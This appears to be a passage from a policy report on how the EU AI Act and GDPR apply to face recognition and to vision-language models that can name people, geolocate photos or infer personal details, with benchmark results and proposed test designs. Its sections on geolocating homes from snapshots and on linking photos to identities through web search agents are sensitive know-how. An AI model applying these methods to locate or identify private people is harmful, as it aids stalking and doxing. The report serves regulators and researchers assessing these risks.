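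These exceptions do not let police search crowds for wanted people in general. In one of the Commission's examples, police at a city festival check every passer-by against a watchlist to find people with outstanding warrants. This is illegal even though some of the warrants are for drug trafficking. The police could use the technology if they had a photo of a particular trafficker and reason to believe he would attend.

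The procedure has several stages:

1. The member state passes a law allowing real-time RBI for some or all of the permitted purposes, and notifies the Commission within 30 days. Without such a law, the police cannot use any of the exceptions.
2. The police force assesses the system's effects on fundamental rights and registers it in an EU database. In an emergency it can register afterwards.
3. The force asks a court or an independent administrative authority to authorise each use. The request must limit the time, the area and the people sought. According to Freshfields, a prosecutor cannot give this authorisation.
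4. In an urgent case the force can start first, but must apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, the force must stop at once and delete the data and results.
5. The force reports each use to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act nationally, and to the data protection authority.

The police also cannot take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone solely because the system reported a match.

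### High-risk systems and searches of recorded footage

Remote biometric identification (RBI) outside the ban is high-risk under point 1(a) of Annex III. This includes live face recognition by private companies, such as a stadium looking for banned fans, and police searches of recordings. The duties of providers of high-risk systems will also apply to RBI systems that the police may use only under the exceptions, because the Act does not ban their sale.

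Data protection law often restricts private users more than the AI Act does. The European Commission cites a Dutch supermarket that could not use live face recognition against shoplifters because it had neither its customers' explicit consent nor another legal basis for processing their biometric data. A French court ruled against a face recognition trial at the entrances of two schools, where badges would have been less intrusive.

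Article 26(10) limits police searches of recorded footage. A police force that wants to search for a particular suspect or convicted person needs authorisation, either in advance or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. Each search must be limited to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. If the request is refused, the force must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. Police cannot run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person. As with live searches, they cannot base a decision that has adverse legal effects solely on a match.

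The limits on searching recordings are looser than the ones on live identification. The offence does not have to be on the Annex II list, so the police can search recordings for a shoplifter. They also need no authorisation for the initial identification of a possible suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This is a large exception, because identifying an unknown person is one of the main reasons to use a face search service.

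Other laws may prohibit some of the uses that the AI Act leaves open. The Commission gives the example of police who identify the organiser of an unannounced protest by comparing CCTV images with photos from social media. The AI Act does not ban this, but the Commission questions whether it would be strictly necessary, as the Law Enforcement Directive requires. It cites *Glukhin v Russia*, a similar case in which the European Court of Human Rights found the use of face recognition disproportionate.

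### Penalties and dates

A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fixed amount is not far above the Dutch fine against Clearview, but 7% of turnover could be far more for a large AI developer. The maximum for EU institutions is €1.5 million. Member states decide whether to fine their own public bodies, so a police force that breaks the ban on real-time RBI may face no fine, which weakens that ban in particular. People affected by a banned practice can also ask a national court for an injunction.

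In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. It left the wording of both biometric bans unchanged and added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI-generated sexual images. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which were due to apply from August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

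| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on untargeted scraping and on police use of real-time RBI | 2 February 2025 |
| Fines for breaking those bans | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk duties for RBI systems, including Article 26(10) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Until December 2027, the AI Act's limits on searching recorded footage do not apply, and police searches depend on national law and the Law Enforcement Directive. The EU exempted systems already on the market by then from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a deadline to comply, in 2030. A supermarket that buys a face recognition system of a type first sold in the EU before December 2027 may never have to meet the Act's high-risk duties, as long as the design stays the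 same.

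## Testing whether a model can name people from their faces

A regulator who wants to restrict a vision-language model because it can identify people needs to know whom the model can name, how often, and how often it gets the name wrong. Researchers have measured parts of this ability carefully, but nearly always with famous faces. Clearview's gallery includes private individuals as well as celebrities, so the case for applying the Clearview precedents to a general-purpose model depends largely on how the model responds to photos of private individuals, and there is very little evidence on that.

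### Matching two photos is a different task

Most face benchmarks for vision-language models measure verification, which means deciding whether two photos show the same person. A model can do this without knowing who anyone is. To name a stranger from their face alone, it must have learned to link that face to a name, so a verification score is weak evidence of whether it can. The score does indicate how useful the model would be to someone who has labelled photos to compare with a new one.

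In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) tested open models on verification, which means deciding whether two photos show the same person. Half of the 6,000 photo pairs in each dataset showed the same person, so guessing would score 50%. Many of the models did no better than that. The best, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 93.28% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of web photos, but only 66.03% on a set with age gaps of 30 years. A dedicated face recognition network scored 99.83% and 98.28% on the same two sets. Qwen2-VL-7B was also much less accurate on African faces (60.40%) than on white faces (76.68%), while the dedicated network exceeded 98% on both. Several newer generations of models have come out since, so the study is more useful as a guide to test design than as a measure of current ability.

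Scores from multiple-choice tests are even harder to interpret. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) tests 28 models on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel point out that the results are not comparable with published scores for face recognition systems, which compare two photos.

NIST, the US standards institute, uses a much stricter verification test for dedicated face recognition algorithms. According to ROC (2025), a company that sells such an algorithm, NIST measures how often an algorithm misses a true match when false matches are limited to one in a million pairs of different people. A dataset with 3,000 pairs of different people is far too small for that test, because even zero false matches would show, with 95% confidence, only that a model's false match rate is below about one in 1,000.

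A model can also score higher on face verification when it recognises the people in the photos, because it can match their names instead of their faces. In one experiment in *VLMs Need Words*, models had to pick which of four faces matched a reference photo. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 83.9% of the time for celebrities it could name and 65.7% for AI-generated faces of people who do not exist. The gap was wider for the smallest Qwen3-VL model, at 77.1% and 41.1%. The standard datasets contain many well-known people, so scores on them may overstate how well these models match strangers.

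Questioning a model in words can also understate what its weights contain. When the researchers directly compared the smallest model's internal representations of the nonexistent faces, the correct match ranked first 70.8% of the time. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) similarly compared embeddings from the models' image encoders, reaching 95.54% on frontal photos of celebrities. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can make such comparisons, so a test of one should include them as well as questions in words.

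### Celebrity naming from CLIP to Qwen

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, OpenAI tested whether the model could name people from their photos. The test used CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos in which lighter-skinned faces are overrepresented. CLIP received a photo and a list of names, and the researchers counted how often it ranked the right name first. With 1,000 names on the list, it was right 43.3% of the time, according to the follow-up paper *Evaluating CLIP* (2021). OpenAI did not consider this competitive with the best systems of the time, but found it noteworthy because CLIP had learned the names from its general training data.

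A longer list of names makes the task harder. Rubab and colleagues, who converted face recognition embeddings into CLIP's format, extended their list from 500 names to 4,000. Accuracy with one of their best networks fell from 61.0% to 49.5%, and accuracy with the photos themselves fell in parallel. A regulator should ask how long the list was before relying on an accuracy figure. An open question, such as "Who is this?", is closer to what a user would type than a question with a list of names.

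*VLMs Need Words* includes a small test with that kind of question. The researchers took one photo of each of 14 East Asian male celebrities and used an image generator to make four new pictures of each man with different clothes, hair and lighting, so the models could not have seen the pictures in training. Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 3, in sizes from 2 to 12 billion parameters, recognised between 8 and 11 of the 14. That count is generous, since one correct answer in four was enough for a man to count as recognised. The researchers had chosen this group because the models recognised its members more consistently than, for example, African male celebrities. The result shows that small open-weight models can name some celebrities from new pictures, but it is not an estimate for celebrities in general.

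Alibaba advertises this ability in its release announcement, *Qwen3-VL*, which lists celebrities first among the things the model can recognise, ahead of anime characters, products and landmarks. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, noted in January 2025 that Alibaba's developers had published an example notebook for the previous version, Qwen2.5-VL, that asked the model to name the people in celebrity photos. A regulator could easily show that Alibaba knew about the ability.

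The Qwen3-VL technical report (Qwen, 2025) may help explain why famous subjects are easier to name. Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops the models, deliberately showed the model prominent subjects more often in training than obscure ones. The report lists animals, landmarks and food among the categories, but not people, so it is unclear whether the same weighting applied to faces.

### Keeping other clues out of the test

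Models can sometimes name the person in a famous photograph without seeing that person's face. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) replaced the faces of public figures in well-known pictures with synthetic ones and asked models who was pictured. Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, named the original person 72.7% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did so 38.6% of the time. Since the original face was gone, the models must have inferred the name from the rest of the scene. An ordinary celebrity test would have counted these answers as successful face recognition.

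The same researchers also tested faces alone. They cropped each picture to the face, put it on a plain background and asked "Is this [name]?", once with the original face and once with the synthetic one. They dropped pictures where the original face was hidden or where they could not get a usable crop without strong clues from what the person was wearing, which left 119 pairs. A model passed a pair if it accepted the original face and rejected the synthetic one. Models sometimes agree with whatever name a question contains, so the researchers also tried wrong names of the same gender.

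| Model | Access | Pairs passed, out of 119 | Accepted a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Hosted | 81 | 2.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | Open-weight | 55 | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Open-weight | 50 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 47 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | Hosted | 4 | – |

On 40 recognisable faces, Kimi-K3 accepted the correct name 87.5% of the time and Qwen3.6-27B 82.5% of the time. Both accepted wrong names far less often. This is good evidence that current open-weight models, including successors to Qwen3-VL, can recognise some public figures from their faces alone.

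A correct answer to a yes/no question about who is in a photo is weaker evidence that a model can name people than a correct answer to an open question, because the yes/no question supplies the name. *Contrastive Privacy* (2026) gives an example with an obscured photo of Leonardo DiCaprio. Gemini 3 Pro could find reasons why he might be in the picture once it had his name, but when asked openly it answered Nigel Farage and Tucker Carlson. Open questions matter more to a regulator worried about strangers being identified in the street. Yes/no questions are closer to the situation of a stalker or employer who already suspects who someone is.

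Testers should also run the uncropped photos, because users will upload those. The difference between the cropped and uncropped results shows how much of the model's success comes from the face. Photos taken for the test are better than published ones, which the model may have memorized as whole images.

### Correct names, wrong names and no name

An accuracy figure counts wrong names and failures to identify someone in the same way, though their consequences are very different. *VLMs Need Words* tested InternVL3.5-14B on four pictures of each of 21 celebrities. The model gave 9 correct names and 65 wrong ones, and answered 10 times that it could not identify the person. A model that declined to name nearly everyone could have the same 11% accuracy, but this one usually gave a wrong name. The prompt was partly responsible, since it told the model to reply only with a name in a fixed format.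 Testers should also try a neutral prompt.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a text-only test of language models' knowledge of people and projects, found that some models mostly answer that they do not recognise an unfamiliar name, while others always produce a confident biography. Giving credit for any fluent answer would overrate the second group. A face-naming test should therefore check every name against the person's actual identity and never treat the absence of a refusal as recognition.

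A refusal to identify someone can also look like a failure to recognise them. GPT-5.6 answered "no" to 112 of the 119 original faces in the *Mandela-Bench* test, which Bao and colleagues interpret as a pattern of refusing to identify people from isolated faces. Where the reason for an answer is unclear, the tester should record that the model gave no name and leave open whether it could have.

A test needs more than one answer per photo, because a model's answers can vary. *Contrastive Privacy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro gave different names when asked the same question repeatedly. Testers can avoid this by setting the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero, as in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*. That makes a test easier to reproduce, but it doesn't show what a user could get by asking repeatedly. If a model names someone correctly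 in 20% of independent attempts, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing the right name at least once. The user would still have to tell the right name from the wrong ones, so a report should give both the average success rate per attempt and the share of people the model named correctly at least once.

### A million photos of private people

The following numbers are invented. Suppose users upload a million photos of private people to a chatbot and ask who they are:

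| Answer | Share | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| No name | 99.4% | 994,000 |
| Wrong name | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| Correct name | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The chatbot would have misnamed the people in 5,000 photos, and five out of every six names it gave would be wrong, yet its developer could truthfully say that it gives a wrong name for only one photo in 200. Each mistake can affect both the person in the photo and the person named, who might be accused of something the other did.

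If the developer cut the wrong names by 90%, to 500, and nothing else changed, fewer people would be misnamed. But two thirds of the names would now be correct, which would make the chatbot more useful for identifying strangers. A regulator needs both counts because a model can become more accurate and more intrusive at the same time.

Small tests cannot establish rates this low. If a model gives no wrong names for 300 people, its true rate of wrong names could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 per million. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% with 95% confidence would require testing about 600 people and getting no wrong names. AI-generated faces make larger tests easier, since any name the model gives for one is wrong, but they cannot be used to measure how often the model correctly names real private people.

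### Comparison with dedicated identification algorithms

NIST's identification tests already report two of these errors separately (NIST, 2021). The false negative identification rate covers searches that miss someone who is in the gallery, and the false positive identification rate covers searches that return a match for someone who isn't in it. Both rates depend on a threshold, the similarity score an algorithm requires before it reports a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

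The largest test in NIST's August 2026 results used a gallery of 12 million identities, according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor that ranked first in most scenarios. The company also says its identification errors in a test with visa and border photos fell by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. Because that figure is relative to the company's earlier score, a regulator can't work out from it alone how many searches fail.

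Rubab and colleagues ran a much smaller test of this kind on CLIP. They gave it a list with the names of only half the celebrities in the test and set a threshold for rejecting the others. When the threshold allowed CLIP to wrongly name at most 1% of the unlisted people, it correctly named 55.5% of those on the list, compared with 83.7% when the limit was 10%. So even with celebrities, CLIP correctly named far fewer people when it had to avoid naming those who were not on the list. The 55.5% figure also varied a good deal depending on which people were in the test.

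A chatbot normally has no threshold for a tester to adjust, and it has no equivalent of NIST's list of people in the gallery. Nobody outside the developer knows exactly whose photos the model was trained on, so a tester has to estimate which people it might recognize.

### Sorting people by fame

One way to do that is to sort test subjects by fame. *NAMESAKES* (2026), a dataset for testing what image generators have memorized about people, contains 1,269 names with a measure of fame based on Wikipedia page views. It pairs each name with a similar-looking invented one, such as Jolie Fuster for Jodie Foster. The test could barely distinguish real names from invented ones for the least famous tenth of the names, so the generators seemed to have memorized little about those people. Vision-language models may behave differently, but the method would work well for them too. The invented names would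 be a useful control for yes/no questions.

Wikipedia page views are an imperfect guide to which faces a model has learned, because models learn faces from captioned photos. A local councillor may have a hundred press photos but hardly any Wikipedia readers. Testers should also count each person's captioned photos online. Each fame group should include enough people of different ethnic groups, ages and genders to compare results between them.

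| Group | How to choose people | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Global celebrities | High page views, many captioned photos | Small open-weight models named 8 to 11 of 14 in an open question |
| Local public figures | A public role, but few page views | CLIP picked the right name from a list for 28.7% of people with 2–3 photos in LFW and 39.4% with 4–10 |
| Private people with some web presence | Volunteers who say which photos of them are public | CLIP picked the right name from a list for 16.0% of people with one photo in LFW |
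| People absent from training data | Volunteers with no photos online, and AI-generated faces | None for open naming questions |

The CLIP figures from Rubab and colleagues are only a rough proxy for results on private people, because someone with a single photo in LFW may have many more elsewhere and may not be a private person.

None of these experiments tested a current open-weight model with open-ended questions about the faces of people known to be private. Bao and colleagues used only public figures, for ethical reasons, and other researchers have relied on celebrity datasets because the photos are already labelled with names. A test with a few hundred consenting volunteers would cost little by the standards of AI development and would give a regulator a first direct estimate of how often such a model names private people. Until someone runs one, a regulator can show that some open-weight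 models recognise celebrities from their faces, but not that they can recognise most of the people in Clearview's gallery.

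## Testing whether a model can find people from clues in a photo

A model that has never learned someone's face may still be able to find them from the rest of the photo. A house front can reveal an address, and a work lanyard and the view from a window may narrow the possibilities to a few people. Stalkers did this before AI could help them. In 2019, one worked out where a Japanese singer lived from a reflection in her eyes in a selfie. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) recreated that kind of photo in *Doxing via the Lens* to test whether general-purpose models can now make the same inference for anyone who uploads a picture.

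### From a photo to a place

Photo geolocation means using what a photo shows to work out where it was taken. Models tend to narrow down the location in steps. Plants, climate and terrain suggest a region, road markings and building styles help narrow it to a country or state, and a shop sign may identify the street.

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photo looking over an outdoor shopping street. The model read the names of three businesses, one of them only faintly visible, and noted the flats above the shops and the red kerbs. Using web search, it found a development in Austin, Texas, that has all three businesses, and suggested which apartment building the photographer had been standing in.

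The researchers also counted which clues appeared in the model's written reasoning. Signs appeared for 69.2% of the photos it placed within 1 km, and architecture for 55.9%. For photos it placed only roughly, the most common clues were the type of environment (79.7%), plants (75.4%) and climate (75.4%).

A model's written reasoning doesn't always show how it reached its answer, so experiments that alter the photo are better evidence. Luo and colleagues showed OpenAI's o3 a photo that it traced to a particular church in Suzhou, China. When they covered the church's steel cross, o3 could name only the city. But many photos contain enough other clues to make up for missing ones. After Shi and colleagues painted over the telling details in their test photos, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini still placed 10.9% of them within 1 km of the correct location, down from 17.0%. The share it placed within 25 km hardly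 changed. Blurring a face, the usual way to anonymise a photo, removes none of these clues.

### What the error distances mean

Researchers usually report the share of photos a model places within a fixed distance of the right spot. By convention, 1 km counts as street level, 25 km as city level and 750 km as country level. The first two labels overstate the precision. A 25 km radius covers almost 2,000 square kilometres, more than Greater London, and a 1 km radius covers about three, which could contain tens of thousands of people or a single farm. California's privacy law uses a stricter threshold, treating location data as "precise" if they place someone within 1,850 feet (564 metres).

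Knowing which country a photo was taken in is rarely enough to find anyone, though it could matter to someone who has fled abroad. Knowing the city becomes dangerous when combined with a name or an employer. Once a stranger knows the street, they can go there and wait. If the photo shows the person's front door, the stranger can also compare it with the houses nearby, so a model can expose a home without giving the house number. Luo and colleagues rate photos of homes as riskier than selfies taken elsewhere, because a stalker is more likely to find someone at their home than at a café where they once took a selfie.

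### From PIGEON to reasoning models

A few years ago, good photo geolocation required a specialised system. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes one built at Stanford using 400,000 Street View images from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where they are. PIGEON divides the world into cells, picks the most likely ones and refines its guess by comparing the images with its training images. On 5,000 new locations it chose the right country 92.0% of the time, but came within 25 km only 40.4% of the time and within 1 km only 5.4%. It also beat a leading professional player in all six of their games. PIGEON received four images covering the view in every direction, which gave it an advantage over someone with an ordinary snapshot. Its developers withheld the weights because of the risk of misuse, although they thought such systems could not yet find streets reliably.

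General-purpose models can now do this without special training. Luo and colleagues took 500 photos in California with iPhones, including selfies and pictures of private homes, and staged many of them to resemble what people post online. They asked 13 models for the address and compared the results with those of 268 people who were not experts but could search the internet. These are some of the results when each model gave a single guess:

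| | Photos answered | Median error | Within 564 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | 88.8% | 30.9 km | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

The best hosted models located about three times as many photos to within 564 metres as the people did, while the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick did only slightly better than the people. Photos of homes were harder to locate than selfies taken elsewhere, and reflections were harder still, with an average of 3.5% located to within 564 metres.

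GPT-4o seems so precise because the median error covers only the photos a model answered, and GPT-4o mostly left the hard ones unanswered. When the researchers told it to reason about the clues first, it answered 73.8% of the photos it had previously left unanswered and placed 11.6% of them within 564 metres. As with faces, a tester who treats a missing answer as a lack of ability will underestimate the model.

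Several generations of models have come out since that study. Shi and colleagues used 525 outdoor photos from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly gave the location away. Google's Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% of them within 1 km and 58.5% within 25 km, for less than 20 US cents per photo. Its median error was 9 km, but its mean error was 521 km because a few answers were very far off. A wrong address can also do harm, because someone may go to a stranger's home.

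Results also depend on how the tester prompts the model and whether it can search the web. With a single plain question, GPT-5-mini located 7.6% of the photos to within 1 km. Web search raised this to 11.1%, and a structured series of prompts with web search raised it to 17.0%. A regulator who tries only the plain question would underestimate by more than half how many photos a determined user could locate this precisely.

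Other studies disagree about how much search helps. In *LocationAgent* (2026), an agent placed 54.3% of photos within 1 km with its search tools and 2.0% without them. Without search, it still placed 47.7% within 25 km, so it often identified the city but rarely the street. Luo and colleagues found a smaller effect on 50 additional photos, where web tools raised the share that o3 placed within 564 metres from 16% to 34%, a difference of nine photos. The photos came from Google Street View and may be easier to trace online than private snapshots. *Where on Earth?* (2025) also found that the benefit at street level varied with the model and the photos. Testers should therefore report results with and without search, since a developer can add or remove a search tool without changing the model.

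Comparisons between studies are unreliable because some sets of photos are much easier than others. Results on one shared benchmark suggest slower progress than the figures above. *SpotAgent* (2026) reports 14.1% of photos located within 1 km on that benchmark, compared with 11.3% for a second model that Haas and colleagues built for single photos.

Human experts still seem to have an advantage. *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026) tested 23 agents that could move around in Street View, and the best did worse than an expert. Many agents failed because they gave no answer or ran out of steps, which may be easier for developers to fix than misreading a scene. *Where on Earth?* also found models less precise than people at fine scales. The California results are consistent with these findings because Luo and colleagues recruited people with less than six months' experience. The comparison with non-experts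 is probably more relevant to safety, since most people with a grudge are not skilled at geolocation.

Small open-weight models may also reveal more about a photo's location than they should. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 11 billion parameters on photos for which human annotators had judged how much location detail was appropriate. For example, a landmark might justify an exact answer, while a private home might justify none. Between 23.0% and 43.6% of the answers were too specific. The study scored how specific the answers were, not whether they were correct, so it does not show that the models can locate photos accurately.

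### Personal details from rooms and belongings

Photos also reveal things about people who are not in them. For *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) collected photos from Reddit, where most users post under pseudonyms, and chose mainly pictures without people. In one example, a model inferred from a football team's logo on a dormitory wall that the resident lived in Wisconsin.

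The researchers asked seven models about eight personal attributes, including age, sex, income, occupation and place of residence. OpenAI's GPT-4V was right 77.6% of the time and the best open model 66.4%. GPT-4V did best on sex (94.5%) and worst on income (46.3%). On where the photo was taken, it scored 79.3% when only the country had to be right, but 34.8% when the answer had to be as precise as the researchers' label. GPT-4V processed the whole set of photos in five minutes for $12, while the researchers took about 40 hours to label it.

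The researchers labelled only what they could work out themselves from each photo, and dropped any label that the poster's recent comments contradicted. A photo with no clues to someone's income therefore did not count in the income score, so these accuracy figures do not apply to photos in general. The study is better evidence that models can replace a patient human investigator than that they can see things a human would miss.

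A single attribute rarely identifies anyone, but several together might. Suppose a city has 200,000 residents and a photo suggests that its owner is a woman in her thirties who works as a teacher. If half the residents are women, one in eight is in her or his thirties and one in 100 teaches, about 125 people fit, treating the three attributes as independent. One more detail, such as the view from her window, could be enough to pick her out. (These numbers are invented.)

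Newer research has moved from single photos to collections. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) introduced a dataset of thousands of annotated photos and an agent that compares a person's photos to infer attributes such as health conditions and psychological traits. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) describes how clues that seem harmless in separate photos can add up to a detailed profile. A test based on one photo per person may therefore understate the risk to anyone with a public social media account.

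Systems that recognise a person across images use clothing, carried items and gait as well as faces, according to *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026).

### I-XRAY and agents that search the web

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, demonstrated I-XRAY, which combined camera glasses with a face search service, a language model and public databases. WBUR (2025) reported that a stranger greeted a man boarding a train at Harvard Square as if he recognised him, and mentioned the man's work. A month later, the man learned from a viral video how the stranger had done it.

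In *I-XRAY*, their account of the project, Nguyen and Ardayfio say that the language model made the process fully automatic. The face search service found pages with matching photos, and the language model inferred the person's name from those pages. A lookup by name could then produce a home address and phone number. The students did not release the system, and they published instructions for removing oneself from the services it relied on. PimEyes, one of those services, banned their accounts, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’*.

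The students gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that such a system can work but not how often. The language model only had to read web pages and connect the information they contained about a person, without recognising any faces. Refusal training aimed at questions about faces would not necessarily stop a model from doing that.

Agents that start from a photo and search the web by themselves are now common in research, though usually for purposes other than identifying people. *SkillRubric* (2026) describes an agent whose learned skills include working out who someone is from weak visual and contextual clues when the image alone is not enough. *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents* (2026) presents a way to train such agents for tasks like shopping and travel planning, and lists privacy-invasive image identification as a possible misuse.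 Neither paper gives a success rate for identifying private people. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) surveys AI tools for investigating people and events from public sources. It found only one paper that worked from images, and that paper was about location.

The best measurements come from tests on text rather than photos. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), agents with web search tried to identify people from descriptions based on their pseudonymous posts, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. In another experiment, the researchers linked accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles. They found up to 55% of the true matches, with 90% of their proposed matches correct. CyberScoop points out that these people were not trying hard to hide. The method might do worse against someone who was.

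A model that can turn a photo into a description of a person's home, job and habits could presumably pass that description to such an agent. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often the two steps together would produce the right name. *AgentDoxx* (2026) found that some open-weight models performed strongly at identifying people from anonymised interviews, so they can do at least the text-based step. It also warns that a hosted service's safeguards may be lost when others run a model independently.

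A regulator could fill this gap by testing with volunteers, as with faces. The volunteers would supply new photos that have never been online, with the coordinates removed from the files, and say which facts about themselves are public. The tester would then record how often the agent found the right person, how often it named someone else, and whether it still succeeded with the face covered.

### Outside the biometric rules

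Since biometric identification under the AI Act requires a comparison with stored bodily or behavioural features, whether it covers a case depends on how someone finds the person:

| How someone finds the person | Biometric identification under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| Matching the face against a face search service's gallery, as in I-XRAY | Yes |
| Matching the person's gait against stored gait data of known people | Yes |
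| Naming the face from a model's weights alone | Probably not |
| Spotting the same coat or bag in a named photo | No |
| Reading a badge, a caption or an online post | No |
| Working out the home address from the house and street | No |

A company could therefore build a product that finds strangers from their surroundings without triggering the Act's rules on remote biometric identification. Data protection law is harder to avoid, because the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. That can include an address inferred from a selfie or a guess about someone's income. A company that collects or infers such information must meet the GDPR's general duties, though not automatically the stricter ones in Article 9 that applied to Clearview's face embeddings. Article 9 also protects information about health, religion and political opinions,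 so a model that infers an illness from the contents of a bathroom shelf could fall under it without analysing anyone's body.

Geolocation is in one respect closer to the Clearview case than naming a face is, because the First-tier Tribunal's idea of behaviour can include where someone is but not their name. A foreign company that sold a tool for tracking people through their photos might therefore meet the GDPR's monitoring test quite easily. But the GDPR does not cover purely personal activity. If that exemption covers a private individual who uses a chatbot to find an ex-partner's new home, the main legal constraints on that person would be the criminal law on stalking and harassment. Any data protection duties would then fall on the companies that supply the tools.

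## Deciding whether data protection law covers the model itself

The developer of a vision-language model may handle personal data when it collects photos for training, when it stores or publishes the trained weights, and when the model answers a question about a photo. The GDPR clearly covers collecting the photos and, if a company runs the model, answering the question. Authorities disagree about whether it covers the weights.

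| | Personal data? | Biometric data? | Controller | Possible legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting training photos | Yes | Only if the developer processes faces to identify people | Developer | Legitimate interests |
| Holding or publishing weights | Disputed, but probably yes if the model can name people | Undecided | Developer, and perhaps anyone who runs a copy | Legitimate interests |
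| Answering a question about a photo | Yes | Probably, if the model names someone from their face | The operator of a hosted model, sometimes with the user; the user of a local copy | Legitimate interests, plus an Article 9 exception for naming faces |

### When a photo becomes biometric data

The GDPR's definition of biometric data, in Article 4(14), covers only data that "allow or confirm" someone's unique identification. Under Recital 51, photos meet this definition only when someone processes them by technical means that make unique identification possible. Article 9 restricts the use of biometric data only when it is "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person. A regulator therefore has to ask both whether the data can identify someone and whether anyone is using them to do so.

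Clearview's embeddings pass both tests easily. CLIP's image encoder is harder to classify because OpenAI built it to match pictures with text, not to compare faces. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* found that encoders of this kind can still match frontal photos of the same celebrity. The GDPR sets no minimum accuracy, so an encoder that can pick one colleague out of a hundred might "allow" identification.

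The purpose condition separates ordinary uses from identification. When a user asks for a caption for a beach photo, nobody is trying to find out who is in it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, gave a similar example in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. A shop that uses a camera to estimate customers' age and sex for advertising stays outside Article 9 if it creates no templates for identifying individuals. If the user instead asks who is in the beach photo, the same encoder computes the same features, but now to identify someone. Article 9 plausibly applies to that request even though the model has no reference database, because the GDPR's definition does not mention one. No regulator seems to have decided such a case.

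### Collecting the training images

A developer is the controller for its own scraping, and using data someone else collected does not avoid the GDPR. In July, the EDPB (2026) published draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI. According to law firm Sidley's summary, *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), the guidelines also cover developers who acquire datasets that others have scraped.

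Most developers will have to rely on legitimate interests. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, reads the draft as effectively ruling out consent, because a scraper has no relationship with the people in the photos and cannot ask them all. The draft also explains how a developer can describe its interest before deciding what a general-purpose model will be used for.

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how to apply the legitimate interests test to AI models. The developer needs a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, and building a conversational assistant can be one. The processing must also be necessary, meaning that the developer could not achieve its purpose just as effectively without personal data. A model can learn to describe a wedding without learning the couple's names. Hintersdorf and colleagues explain that Conceptual Captions, a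 set of millions of captioned images, has general words such as "actor" in place of names. A developer that wants its model to recognise heads of state could keep those names and remove others, but sorting public figures from private people in hundreds of millions of captions would produce many mistakes.

Finally, the developer's interest must be weighed against the interests of the people in the photos. The EDPB lists relevant factors, including the scale of the collection, the privacy settings of the source website, and whether people know that their data are online. It also warns that processing location data can seriously affect people, so a developer that trains a model to work out where private snapshots were taken will find this test harder to pass.

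At least one court has accepted legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI training. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. But the court was ruling only on an interim injunction, and Meta could notify its users and let them object. A company that scrapes strangers' photos usually cannot do either, so the ruling is of limited help to it.

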